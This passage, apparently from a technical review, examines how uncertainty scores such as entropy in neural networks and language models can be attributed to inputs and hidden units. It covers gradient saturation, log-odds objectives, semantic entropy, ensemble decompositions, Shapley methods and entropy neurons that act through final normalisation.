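Halving A's logits gives (4, 0, 0, 0) and raises entropy from 0.009 to 0.262 nats. The top token stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.999 to 0.948. The variance at A is 0.064, so the first-order estimate of the rise is 0.032, about an eighth of the real one. Saturation hides changes of scale just as it hides changes in a single logit. (Entropy neurons act largely through such changes of scale.)

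Scaling can't break a tie, though, so B's top two options stay equally likely however large b becomes, and B's entropy never falls below ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Scaling up can remove at most 0.09 of B's 0.783 nats, while a component that favours one option can remove nearly all of it. Two outputs with the same entropy may therefore need different explanations, one about the overall size of the logits and the other about competition between particular answers.

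These results hold at one output position and may not hold for the whole sequence a language model writes. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with a probability of 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the probability that the first token is 1 from about 0.60 to 0.52. This makes the first token more random, but it also makes 0 more likely, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the second token. The entropy of the two-token sequence therefore falls from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. A component that lowers entropy at one token could likewise make a less certain continuation more likely.

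### Log-probability, margin and log-odds

Simpler objectives than entropy can be used to study why one particular answer leads. The simplest is that answer's raw logit, but it has the same flaw as the uncentred top-k sum. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter an image classifier so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of an internal layer. Heatmaps based on the logits became badly distorted, while the probabilities and the heatmaps based on them stayed the same.

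Log-probability, margin and log-odds all ignore a shift common to every logit. The log-odds of the first option compares its probability with that of everything else together:

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] = z₁ − ln Σⱼ≠₁ exp(zⱼ).

The table compares the objectives on the two changes for which entropy gave poor estimates. The first is the contribution of A's top logit, estimated from the slope at A. The second is the move from B to B′, estimated from the slope at B. The margin here is the first logit minus the second, chosen in advance.

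| Objective | A: estimate | A: actual | B to B′: estimate | B to B′: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.064 | −1.377 | 0 | −0.660 |
| Log-probability | 0.008 | 1.385 | 2.000 | 0.688 |
| Margin | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Log-odds | 8 | 8 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Log-probability reflects the broken tie because it is computed for the specific option being explained, but it saturates at A even more severely than entropy. The margin is exact because it is the difference between two logits. Log-odds is almost as accurate and includes all the competing options.

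In language models, the difference between log-probability and log-odds comes down to one factor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that

gradient of ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of ln[p/(1 − p)].

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −ln p, so its gradient contains the same factor and shrinks toward zero as the token's probability p approaches 1. At A, the factor is 0.001.

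Yu and colleagues tried to find the training documents that had taught a model a given fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns, so they knew which documents were responsible. In one setting, each fact appeared in 50 documents, among distractors that imitated the wording of the test question. A simple method that compares gradients found 1 per cent of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35 per cent with log-odds. It found all of them when the team also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

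The improvement carried over to an existing benchmark, where the team deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With log-odds, the established method TRAK evidently found documents that mattered more, since deleting them reduced accuracy by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent before the change.

This is good evidence that saturation does practical harm, but it doesn't carry over directly to neurons and attention heads. For one token in one output, 1 − p is the same for every component, so the gradients of log-probability and log-odds rank components in the same order. The factor matters when researchers average over outputs or apply a fixed cutoff, because it shrinks the scores from confident outputs to nearly zero. Yu and colleagues added up scores over whole documents, where the tokens that stated the fact were often the ones the model predicted most confidently.

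The best tradeoff between saturation and robustness depends on the attribution method. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities but say that methods relying on a single gradient may do better with logits. When they tried log-probabilities, the heatmaps were mostly much like those from probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that attributions of logits located the relevant parts of an image better, for both single-gradient and path-based methods. Neither paper tested attributions of entropy.

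Attribution can also be done without gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a word in the prompt by how much the response's log-probability changes when the word is replaced by an average over all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Because this measures a finite change, it still works where the gradient is zero.

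The margin and log-odds still can't replace entropy. Halving A gives an output with the same margin as B′, but its entropy is 0.262 nats compared with 0.124, because its lower-ranked alternatives are closer to the top one. Log-odds would reflect that difference but, like the top probability, it doesn't distinguish one strong alternative from thousands of weak ones. Entropy is the objective to use when the number of serious alternatives matters.

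### Uncertainty about words and uncertainty about answers

Many of those alternatives may not differ in any way that matters. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a story that began "The police officer walked into the room". Given the rest of the story and the model's continuation, the model assigned much higher probability to "customs" and "security" than to "police" in that position, which they attribute to the kind of English in its training data. The story is about an officer examining a doorknob and would go much the same way with any of the three words, but entropy at that position counts them as fully separate outcomes.

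Semantic entropy tries to remove this kind of uncertainty by grouping answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy:

H_sem = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the total probability of all the answers with meaning c. In practice, one samples several complete answers to a question and uses another language model to judge which of them agree.

Suppose B's four options are complete answers to a question about the capital of France. The two favourites are "Paris" and "It's Paris", and the others name two different cities. Ordinary entropy is 0.783 nats, but semantic entropy is only 0.103 because one meaning has 98 per cent of the probability. The remaining 0.681 nats (the figures differ slightly due to rounding) are uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. If a component moves the model from B to B′, ordinary entropy falls by 0.660 nats and semantic entropy by 0.069. Even an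 accurate attribution of ordinary entropy would make this component look very important, although it mainly affects the phrasing.

With the groups fixed, semantic entropy has a slope much like the ordinary one:

∂H_sem/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln P(c) + H_sem),

where c is the group that contains option i. This works when each option is a single token. Full answers run over many tokens, and there are far too many possible ones to list, so researchers have to estimate semantic entropy from samples. Tracing it back to components then means following several answers through many steps of generation, and a judge that groups them wrongly changes the number to explain.

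Mattei and Loureiro similarly distinguish calibration in predicting the next token from calibration in answering questions correctly. They report that language models are reasonably well calibrated at both after their initial training, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning may worsen this calibration.

Neither form of entropy distinguishes a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Swapping A's first two logits gives (0, 8, 0, 0), a different answer with the same entropy. Similarly, when Arora and colleagues ablated the "capital city first token" cluster in the Dallas question, the model answered "Texas" almost as confidently as it had answered "Austin". The cluster would look unimportant if judged by entropy alone. Semantic entropy wouldn't help, because "Austin" and "Texas" form separate groups and the model still puts nearly all its probability on one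 of them.

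## How is an uncertainty score divided among inputs and hidden units?

Most methods for dividing an uncertainty score date from 2021 to 2023 and were designed for classifiers of images and tabular data. They usually divide the score among pixels or table columns, but many could also score hidden units. Information about the input reaches later layers only through the activations of the layers before them, so researchers can treat one layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network and score those instead. In a transformer, the scored layer has to be the residual stream at every position, because the stream also carries information that bypasses the neurons.

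### A better starting image and path

The obvious approach is to apply integrated gradients to the entropy of the output instead of a label's probability. This method generally did poorly in tests by Perez and colleagues, although its result looked sensible for one picture that was difficult for a classifier of cats and dogs. It highlighted a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty.

Some researchers blame the black image that usually serves as the baseline for flaws in pixel-level uncertainty scores. Black pixels match this baseline, so they always score zero, even when a dark gap makes a digit hard to read. The straight path from the black image to the input also passes through dimmed pictures unlike any in the training data, which adds noise to the scores. SHAP, a popular method that replaces groups of inputs with reference values and averages the effects, also depends heavily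 on the choice of reference.

As the previous section mentioned, Perez and colleagues start instead from a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class with near certainty. They find this image and the path from it with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short vector while the other turns such vectors back into images. They search for a vector that produces a suitable starting image, then move gradually from it to one that reproduces the original, turning every step into an image. A short straight segment corrects any remaining difference from the real picture. Pixel i's score along the path x(α) is

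∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα.

To test the scores, they blurred the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much of the entropy this removed. The table gives the results with 5 per cent of pixels blurred for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes and smiling faces.

| | Digits | Clothes | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, usual baseline | 51% | 20% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients, new baseline | 87% | 43% | 18% |
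| Integrated gradients, new baseline and path | 87% | 39% | 32% |
| SHAP, usual reference | 32% | 22% | – |
| SHAP, new reference | 68% | 30% | – |

On the small grey images, all of the improvement comes from the new baseline. The new path improves results a lot for smiles, but by only two or three percentage points for arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

The explanation also depends on which class the network gives a slightly higher probability. Suppose a digit could be a 4 or a 9. If 4 is more probable, the path starts from a clear 4, and the method attributes the uncertainty to the strokes that nearly close the top. If 9 is more probable, the path starts from a clear 9, and the method attributes the uncertainty to the gap. A tiny change in the image could therefore replace one explanation with the other.

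Like ordinary integrated gradients, the method works for hidden units, and it stays complete if the scores cover a whole layer. Finding a path is harder for text than for images because words don't change gradually as pixels do. Perez and colleagues limit their method to data for which a generative model can produce realistic images.

### Noisy data or limited knowledge

Two outputs can be equally uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when a digit is written so badly that people disagree about what it is, and collecting more data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data can reduce. It can arise, for example, when the training data contained few similar cases.

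Separating them requires several versions of the model. These may be networks trained from different random starting weights, called an ensemble, or samples from a Bayesian network's distribution over weights. If network s gives the probabilities pˢ and the average over all networks is p̄, the usual decomposition is

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pˢ)] + average of H(pˢ).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The part in brackets is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and the last term is the aleatoric uncertainty.

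For example, here are two ensembles of two networks each, with their uncertainties in nats.

| Logits of the two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0, 0) | 0.699 | 0.009 | 0.690 |

In the first ensemble, both networks rate the same two answers as about equally likely. In the second, each network puts almost all the probability on one answer, but that answer differs between networks.

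With only one network, p̄ is the same as p¹, so the epistemic part is always zero. The formula counts all the output entropy of a single language model as aleatoric, even when the output is uncertain only because the training data didn't cover the question. Attributing that entropy to components can't show which kind of uncertainty each one contributes to.

Ensembles also make hidden units harder to score. The networks share the same input pixels, but a neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another that started from different weights. Dropout avoids this problem by running a single network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, so each neuron is the same unit in every run.

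### Passing uncertainty back through the softmax

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduces UA-Backprop, which can divide epistemic, aleatoric or total uncertainty among pixels without a baseline image or generative model. To avoid the vanishing gradients of entropy, it passes back fixed shares of the uncertainty instead of multiplying by the gradients.

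The method first divides the uncertainty among the output options. Entropy is a sum over these options, so option j contributes −p̄ⱼ ln p̄ⱼ to the total. Its aleatoric contribution is the average of −pⱼˢ ln pⱼˢ over the networks, and its epistemic contribution is its total contribution minus the aleatoric one.

Next, each option's contribution passes to the logits. In each network, logit i receives this share of option j's contribution:

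wᵢⱼ = exp((1[i=j] − pᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((1[k=j] − pₖ)/τ).

The expression 1[i=j] − pᵢ is the slope of the softmax divided by pⱼ, and τ controls how evenly the method spreads the contribution. The shares always add up to 1, so the method distributes all of the uncertainty even where the softmax is almost flat.

The last step divides each logit's score among the pixels. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, a pixel's relevance to a logit depends on the absolute value of its gradient times its brightness, and on similar terms for the network's biases. The method scales each logit's relevance map to add up to 1, weights the maps by the logits' scores, and averages over the networks.

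The table shows the results of the first two steps for a single network with logits B = (4, 4, 0, 0), using the values of τ that Wang and colleagues chose for MNIST (0.08) and for their colour images (0.55). It also includes integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for comparison.

| | Each leading logit | Each other logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop, τ = 0.08 | 0.348 | 0.043 | 0.783 |
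| UA-Backprop, τ = 0.55 | 0.213 | 0.178 | 0.783 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.302 | 0 | −0.603 |

(The sums come from unrounded scores.) Both settings satisfy completeness, but they attribute different amounts of the entropy to the two unlikely options.

UA-Backprop is designed to give only positive scores because Wang and colleagues reason that flaws in an input can only add to uncertainty. That makes sense when looking for a smudge on a digit, but it means that a component that makes the model more certain cannot get a negative score. If one neuron raises the first logit and lowers the second while another does the reverse, taking absolute values gives both the same score. The method could be extended to hidden units, but it would show only which units are involved in the uncertainty, not whether they raise or lower it.

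In one experiment, the team replaced a square patch in each image with the corresponding patch from a training image, then checked whether the epistemic scores located the replacement. They tested this on the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. UA-Backprop found the patch in 26 per cent of cases on average, compared with 23 per cent for the best alternative and 8 per cent for integrated gradients.

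The method is fast on small images. It takes 0.34 seconds for a digit, compared with 6.93 seconds for CLUE, Antorán and colleagues' method of searching for a similar but less uncertain input. However, the final step requires a separate map for every class and network. That is manageable with ten classes but would take a lot of computation with a language model's vocabulary.

### Shapley values with entropy as the payoff

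Shapley values, introduced in the first section, treat features as players who join a game one at a time, and score each feature by the average change it makes to the payoff. The payoff is usually the model's prediction, but *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses the prediction's entropy instead.

They give an example with two features, X and Z, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit, because Z has no effect on the average outcome. But Z entirely determines how uncertain the prediction is. The entropy is

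½ ln(2πe) + ln Z,

and ln Z averages −1 across all inputs. With entropy as the payoff, X therefore scores zero and Z scores ln Z + 1. This is +0.89 nats for Z = 0.9 and −1.30 for Z = 0.1. A positive score means that the feature makes this prediction more uncertain than the average one, and the scores add up to the difference from that average.

The results depend on how the calculation handles features that haven't been added yet. The calculation above averages the entropies of the predictions over every possible value of a missing feature. Averaging the predictions first and then calculating the entropy would count not knowing the feature as a source of uncertainty.

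Suppose X and Z are independent coin flips. If Z = 0, the outcome is the same as X, and if Z = 1, it is another coin flip. These are the scores in nats when Z = 0, so that the final prediction is certain:

| | X | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the entropies | 0 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Average the predictions first | −0.412 | −0.281 | −0.693 |

Averaging the entropies gives Z all the credit, because only Z determines whether the model is certain. Averaging the predictions also credits X, because someone trying to guess the outcome needs to know X. Averaging the entropies is better for explaining why a model is more confident on one input than on another. Watson and colleagues use this method in their experiments, and it requires only the model's ordinary predictions.

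In one of these experiments, five features determined the mean of an outcome and five others determined its variance. The variance scores of the five features that affected only the mean correctly stayed close to zero. The team also scored the words in film reviews for a transformer that classified them as positive or negative. One of the most confusing sentences was "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". This result is plausible, but a couple of highlighted reviews are weak evidence that the scores are accurate in general.

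For numerical outcomes, the team trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then explained the second model. Scoring the second model's hidden units would explain that model but not the original. A classifier avoids this problem because the entropy is computed from its own output.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With 40 features, an exact score for one of them involves more than 500 billion combinations of the others. Sampling reduces the computation, but a layer with thousands of neurons would still require a lot. Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler method in *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*. It shuffles one feature's values among the test examples and measures the change in entropy. This shows how much the feature matters across a dataset, but not why a particular prediction is uncertain.

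Shapley values can also be zero for components that keep a model uncertain. In the previous section's example, two opposing components, (2, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, 0, 0), keep the model at the tie B. Whichever component is added first lowers entropy by 0.660 nats, and the other then raises it by the same amount. Averaged over both orders, each component's Shapley value is zero, although ablation detects both.

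Under completeness, if two components together leave the uncertainty score unchanged, their attribution scores must add up to zero. If the components also play equivalent roles, their scores must be equal, so both are zero. Finding such a pair requires either giving up completeness or scoring the components jointly.

### Uncertainty about several outputs

A weather forecast for the next eight hours is uncertain about each hour, but also about how the hours go together. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend Watson and colleagues' method to such predictions by using three different payoffs:

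- The marginal payoff is the entropy of one output on its own, H(Yₜ).
- The sequential payoff is the entropy that remains once the earlier outputs are known, H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁).
- The joint payoff is the entropy of all the outputs together, H(Y₁, …, Y_T).

The sequential entropies add up to the joint entropy, so a feature's sequential scores add up to its joint score. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the marginal scores shows how the feature affects the dependence between outputs.

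Suppose a forecast consists of two normally distributed temperatures, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, their joint entropy is 2.838 nats. If their correlation is 0.92, the joint entropy is only 1.901 nats, because knowing one temperature makes the other much easier to predict. A feature that changes only the correlation would get marginal scores of zero, even though it can remove almost a nat of joint uncertainty. Koenen and colleagues built an artificial example in which such a feature had no effect on the marginal scores but was the largest negative contributor to the sequential ones.

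In a model of bicycle rentals, the temperature at 6 a.m. on one weekend day made the whole day's forecast less uncertain while making the different times of day more dependent on each other. Chronos, a large pretrained model, and DeepAR forecast electricity use about equally well, but dependence between time steps accounted for much more of the attribution in Chronos. The size of the difference is unclear because two ways of estimating Chronos's entropies gave quite different results.

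The same distinction applies to language models, because text is also a sequence of outputs. For example, in Mattei and Loureiro's two-token model from the previous section, sequential entropies would show that the fall in joint entropy comes from the second token. Koenen and colleagues tested their method only on numerical forecasts, and applying it to text would require estimating entropy over a huge number of possible continuations.

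### Predicted variance and disagreement between networks

Predicting a number allows a simpler approach, because a network can output its own estimate of the noise. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give a network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The training loss for an outcome y is

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

A large error adds less to the loss if the network predicted a high variance, but the first term of the loss penalises predicting a high variance everywhere. Training is more stable because the team first trains the network to predict the mean and then switches to this loss. They can then explain the variance output with any standard method, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

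In an artificial dataset with 75 features, SHAP scores for the variance correctly identified all five features that affected the noise. In their IJCAI 2025 study, Iversen and colleagues report that their approach beat more complicated methods, including CLUE and Watson and colleagues' method, in most of their tests. The results suggest that the difficulties with entropy come partly from the objective itself. For a normal distribution, entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so attributing the variance explains the same uncertainty on a different scale.

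Hidden units are easy to include because the variance is an ordinary output of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods the team tested, passes the output's score back one layer at a time, giving every hidden neuron a score. Researchers can also add a variance output to an existing network, but this requires further training, which could change the network they wanted to explain.

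The variance output measures only aleatoric uncertainty. For the epistemic kind, Iversen and colleagues describe a method that Bley and colleagues published in 2025, which compares attributions across an ensemble. Suppose that each network's attribution scores a₁, a₂, … add up to its prediction. The variance of the predictions is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) measures how the scores of features i and j vary together from network to network. Bley and colleagues call their approach second-order because it attributes uncertainty to pairs of features as well as to single ones.

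For example, suppose one network gives two features the scores (3, 1) and another gives them (1, −1). The predictions are 4 and 0, with a variance of 4. Each feature contributes 1 on its own, and the remaining 2 comes from their covariance. If the scores were (3, −1) and (1, 1) instead, both networks would predict 2 and the variance would be zero. Each feature would still contribute 1 because the networks disagree about both, but the covariance would contribute −2 because these disagreements cancel out.

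The method requires an ensemble and can't explain aleatoric uncertainty. Using it on hidden neurons would also require the networks to have matching neurons, as they do with dropout.

### Choosing between the methods

The best choice depends on the kind of uncertainty, the available models and whether the sign of a score matters. The table compares the main requirements.

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | What the scores add up to | Hidden units |
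|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated path (Perez and colleagues) | A generative model | Two searches and a path for each input | Almost all the entropy | Yes, for a complete layer |
| UA-Backprop (Wang and colleagues) | Several networks, for epistemic uncertainty | A map for each class and network | The chosen uncertainty | Possible, but without signs |
| Entropy Shapley values (Watson and colleagues) | Reference data | Many combinations of features | The difference from average entropy | Possible, but expensive |
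| Entropy hierarchy (Koenen and colleagues) | A joint distribution or samples from it | The same, plus entropy estimates | The difference from average entropy, for each payoff | Possible, but expensive |
| Predicted variance (Iversen and colleagues) | A variance output | Depends on the attribution method | Depends on the attribution method | Yes |
| Covariance of attributions (Bley and colleagues) | An ensemble | An attribution for each network | The variance between networks | Only with matching neurons |

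The methods are hard to rank by their published results. At the 5 per cent mark on MNIST, CLUE removed 29 per cent of the uncertainty in Perez and colleagues' blurring test but 87 per cent in Wang and colleagues' version. The first test measured total entropy, while the second measured epistemic uncertainty on the 100 most uncertain images and adjusted the blur for each one. Wang and colleagues also left out the generated-path method, so their results don't show how that method compares.

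For the hidden units of a language model, integrated gradients along a well-chosen path seem the most practical of these options because they keep the sign of each score and don't need an ensemble. The baseline could be a similar prompt that the model answers with near certainty, instead of the generated image, and the path would run between the two prompts' activations. But real text might never produce the activations along that path, which would bring back the problem Perez and colleagues found with dimmed images.

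## Why can an attribution miss the neurons that control confidence?

A hidden unit's score usually depends on what it adds to the logits. But some neurons in language models have a large effect on output entropy while adding almost nothing to any logit. They change entropy through the final normalisation, which divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size. Several popular attribution methods treat that divisor as a constant, so they give these neurons scores close to zero.

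### Large weights with no obvious purpose

An active MLP neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying the same weights by the unembedding roughly shows which tokens the neuron favours. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, used this kind of projection to study GPT-2 medium as it completed 100 factual statements. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large weights, but their projections were unusually close to uniform over the vocabulary.

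Katz and Belinkov inferred from this that the neurons don't change the final probabilities much. They called them regularisation neurons and suggested that they might add a kind of constant bias to the stream. They ran no causal tests, and their inference holds only if a neuron can't affect the probabilities in some other way.

Training normally includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so weights that stay large are probably useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in a replica of GPT-2 medium. Most were uninteresting, but the fifteenth largest had an effect on the logits that varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. It was also in the last layer, so it couldn't act through later neurons or attention heads, and the only remaining way for it to affect the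 output was through the final normalisation.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons. The divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the correct next token kept roughly the same rank, much like the effect of raising the temperature. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction, lowered both the divisor and the entropy. They called the first kind entropy neurons and the second kind anti-entropy neurons.

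They cautioned that setting an activation by hand doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, and noted that a higher activation of the entropy neuron sometimes lowered entropy.

### Directions that barely affect the logits

Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism in more detail, starting with a way to find such neurons from the weights alone. If w is a neuron's output weights and uₜ is the unembedding's row for token t, they calculate

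LogitVar(w) = Varₜ[(uₜ · w) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖)],

where Varₜ is the variance over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is low if the neuron adds almost nothing to the logits, and also if it adds about the same amount to all of them, which the softmax ignores. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons combined a very low LogitVar with large weights. Stolfo and colleagues selected six of them.

It's surprising that such neurons can exist, because the unembedding of GPT-2 Small has far more outputs than inputs, so every direction in the residual stream could affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether every direction does, using a singular value decomposition. This splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly a step in that direction changes the logits. The values drop sharply to almost zero around number 755, so about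 a dozen directions have hardly any effect. The researchers call these directions an effective null space, after the null space of a matrix, which is the set of directions it sends to zero.

All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. The team measures this with

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖,

where the columns of V₀ are the near-null directions. A neuron with ρ = 1 writes only into the effective null space. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a later study of how models choose between what a prompt says and what they learned in training, describes entropy neurons by the same two measures.

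Dropout may help create the null space, because it encourages a network to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and it doesn't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

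### Measuring the effect of the divisor

A neuron that writes into the null space makes the residual stream longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits. To check that entropy neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, both times setting its activation to its average and measuring the change in cross-entropy loss.

- For the total effect (TE), they recalculated the divisor after the ablation.
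- For the direct effect (DE), they kept the divisor at its original value.

They averaged the absolute changes over 25,600 tokens of web text and calculated 1 − DE/TE, roughly the share of the effect that depends on the divisor. The total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of the six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

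The ratio picks out neurons that do little besides change the divisor. Measuring only how much the divisor's change affects the loss could also pick out neurons with large weights that promote one specific token, because they change the divisor too.

Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, to varying degrees. The divisor accounts for around 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Gemma 2B and in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. A method that ignores the divisor should therefore miss less of the effect in Pythia and Gemma. They suspect that the models differ because of their architecture and training, but they didn't investigate this in detail.

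They also answered part of Gurnee and colleagues' worry about artificial activations. In GPT-2 Small, they capped the activation of one of the strongest entropy neurons at its average, which changed its behavior only when it was more active than average. The results on ordinary text suggest that the neuron works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron became active and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B has a similar effect.

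### A network with three numbers

The residual stream in this toy network is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and the two logits are

z₁ = 6x₁/‖x‖ and z₂ = 6x₂/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the stream. The third coordinate is the null space, because it appears in the logits only through the length. Suppose the rest of the network writes (3, 1, 0) and an entropy neuron then adds 4 to the third coordinate.

| Residual stream | Length | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
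|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 | (5.69, 1.90) | 0.978 | 0.106 |
| (3, 1, 4) | 5.10 | (3.53, 1.18) | 0.913 | 0.295 |

The neuron reduces both logits by 38 per cent, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1.61. The order of the options doesn't change, but the entropy nearly triples.

We should be able to learn something about this neuron by attributing the first logit, which is 3.53 at (3, 1, 4). The table compares three ways of scoring the coordinates. Frozen normalisation multiplies each coordinate's gradient by its activation, treating the length as a constant. Live normalisation does the same but lets the gradient pass through the length as well. Ablation sets one coordinate to zero and recalculates everything.

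| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (entropy neuron) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalisation | 3.53 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Live normalisation | 2.31 | −0.14 | −2.17 | 0 |
| Ablation | 3.53 | −0.07 | −2.16 | 1.30 |

With frozen normalisation, the scores add up to the logit, but the entropy neuron's score is zero. With live normalisation, its score nearly equals the effect of removing it, but the scores add up to zero, so they can't be read as shares of 3.53.

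This happens in any network where the final normalisation works this way. Doubling the whole stream to (6, 2, 8) also doubles its length, so the logits stay the same. The sum of all the gradient-times-activation scores is the first-order effect of increasing every part of the stream by the same percentage. As that changes nothing, the scores have to cancel out. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove this for any differentiable loss, and the same proof covers entropy, the margin or any other smooth function of the logits. (It ignores the tiny constant ε in real normalisation layers.)

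*Transforming Rank* (2026), which studies how normalisation affects signals in deep networks, gives a compact description of the difference. For RMSNorm with its learned scaling set to 1, the matrices of slopes are

live: (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)
frozen: (√d/‖x‖) I,

where d is the number of entries in the stream, I is the identity matrix and x̂ is the stream scaled to length 1. Both versions produce the same output when the network runs. On the way back, the live version also removes the part of the gradient that points along the stream itself. That part contains the effect of making the stream longer or shorter.

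The live version also helps explain why the same neuron could sometimes have the opposite effect. If the stream were already (3, 1, −4), adding 4 to the third coordinate would shorten it to (3, 1, 0) and raise the top probability from 0.913 to 0.978. So whether writing in a null direction lowers or raises confidence depends on what is already in the stream. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues saw a higher activation lower entropy, although they suspected a more complicated mechanism. An anti-entropy neuron could work in the same way, by cancelling what an entropy neuron has written.

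### Why researchers freeze the divisor anyway

Freezing normalisation helps when the goal is to explain which answer the model gave. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the divisor constant so that the total score stays the same as it passes from layer to layer. This prevents the cancelling caused by live normalisation, which the paper calls "relevance collapse". Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the divisor in their attribution graphs, for a similar reason. With all the nonlinear steps frozen, a feature's input is exactly the sum of the edges leading into it.

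The two methods use these rules when passing scores backwards:

| Operation | RelP | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the divisor constant | Hold the divisor constant |
| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Activation function | Treats x·g(x) as x times a constant | Block the gradient through the MLP and use learned features instead |
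| Product of two signals | Gives each half the credit | Same as for the activation function, if inside the MLP |
| Linear step | Uses the ordinary gradient or a variant of it | Use the ordinary gradient |

Arora and colleagues use the same approach on the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including the frozen divisor in RMSNorm.

These rules performed well in published tests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared each method's scores with the exact effects measured by activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", with the two people's roles swapped within each pair. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

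However, missing an entropy neuron would barely change the result of this test. The test uses the difference between two logits and scores the change in activation from one prompt to the other. Swapping two names probably changes which answer is right much more than how sure the model is, so an entropy neuron would have a similar activation in both prompts and get a low score even with live normalisation. The team also summed the scores over the dimensions of each block's output instead of scoring single neurons.

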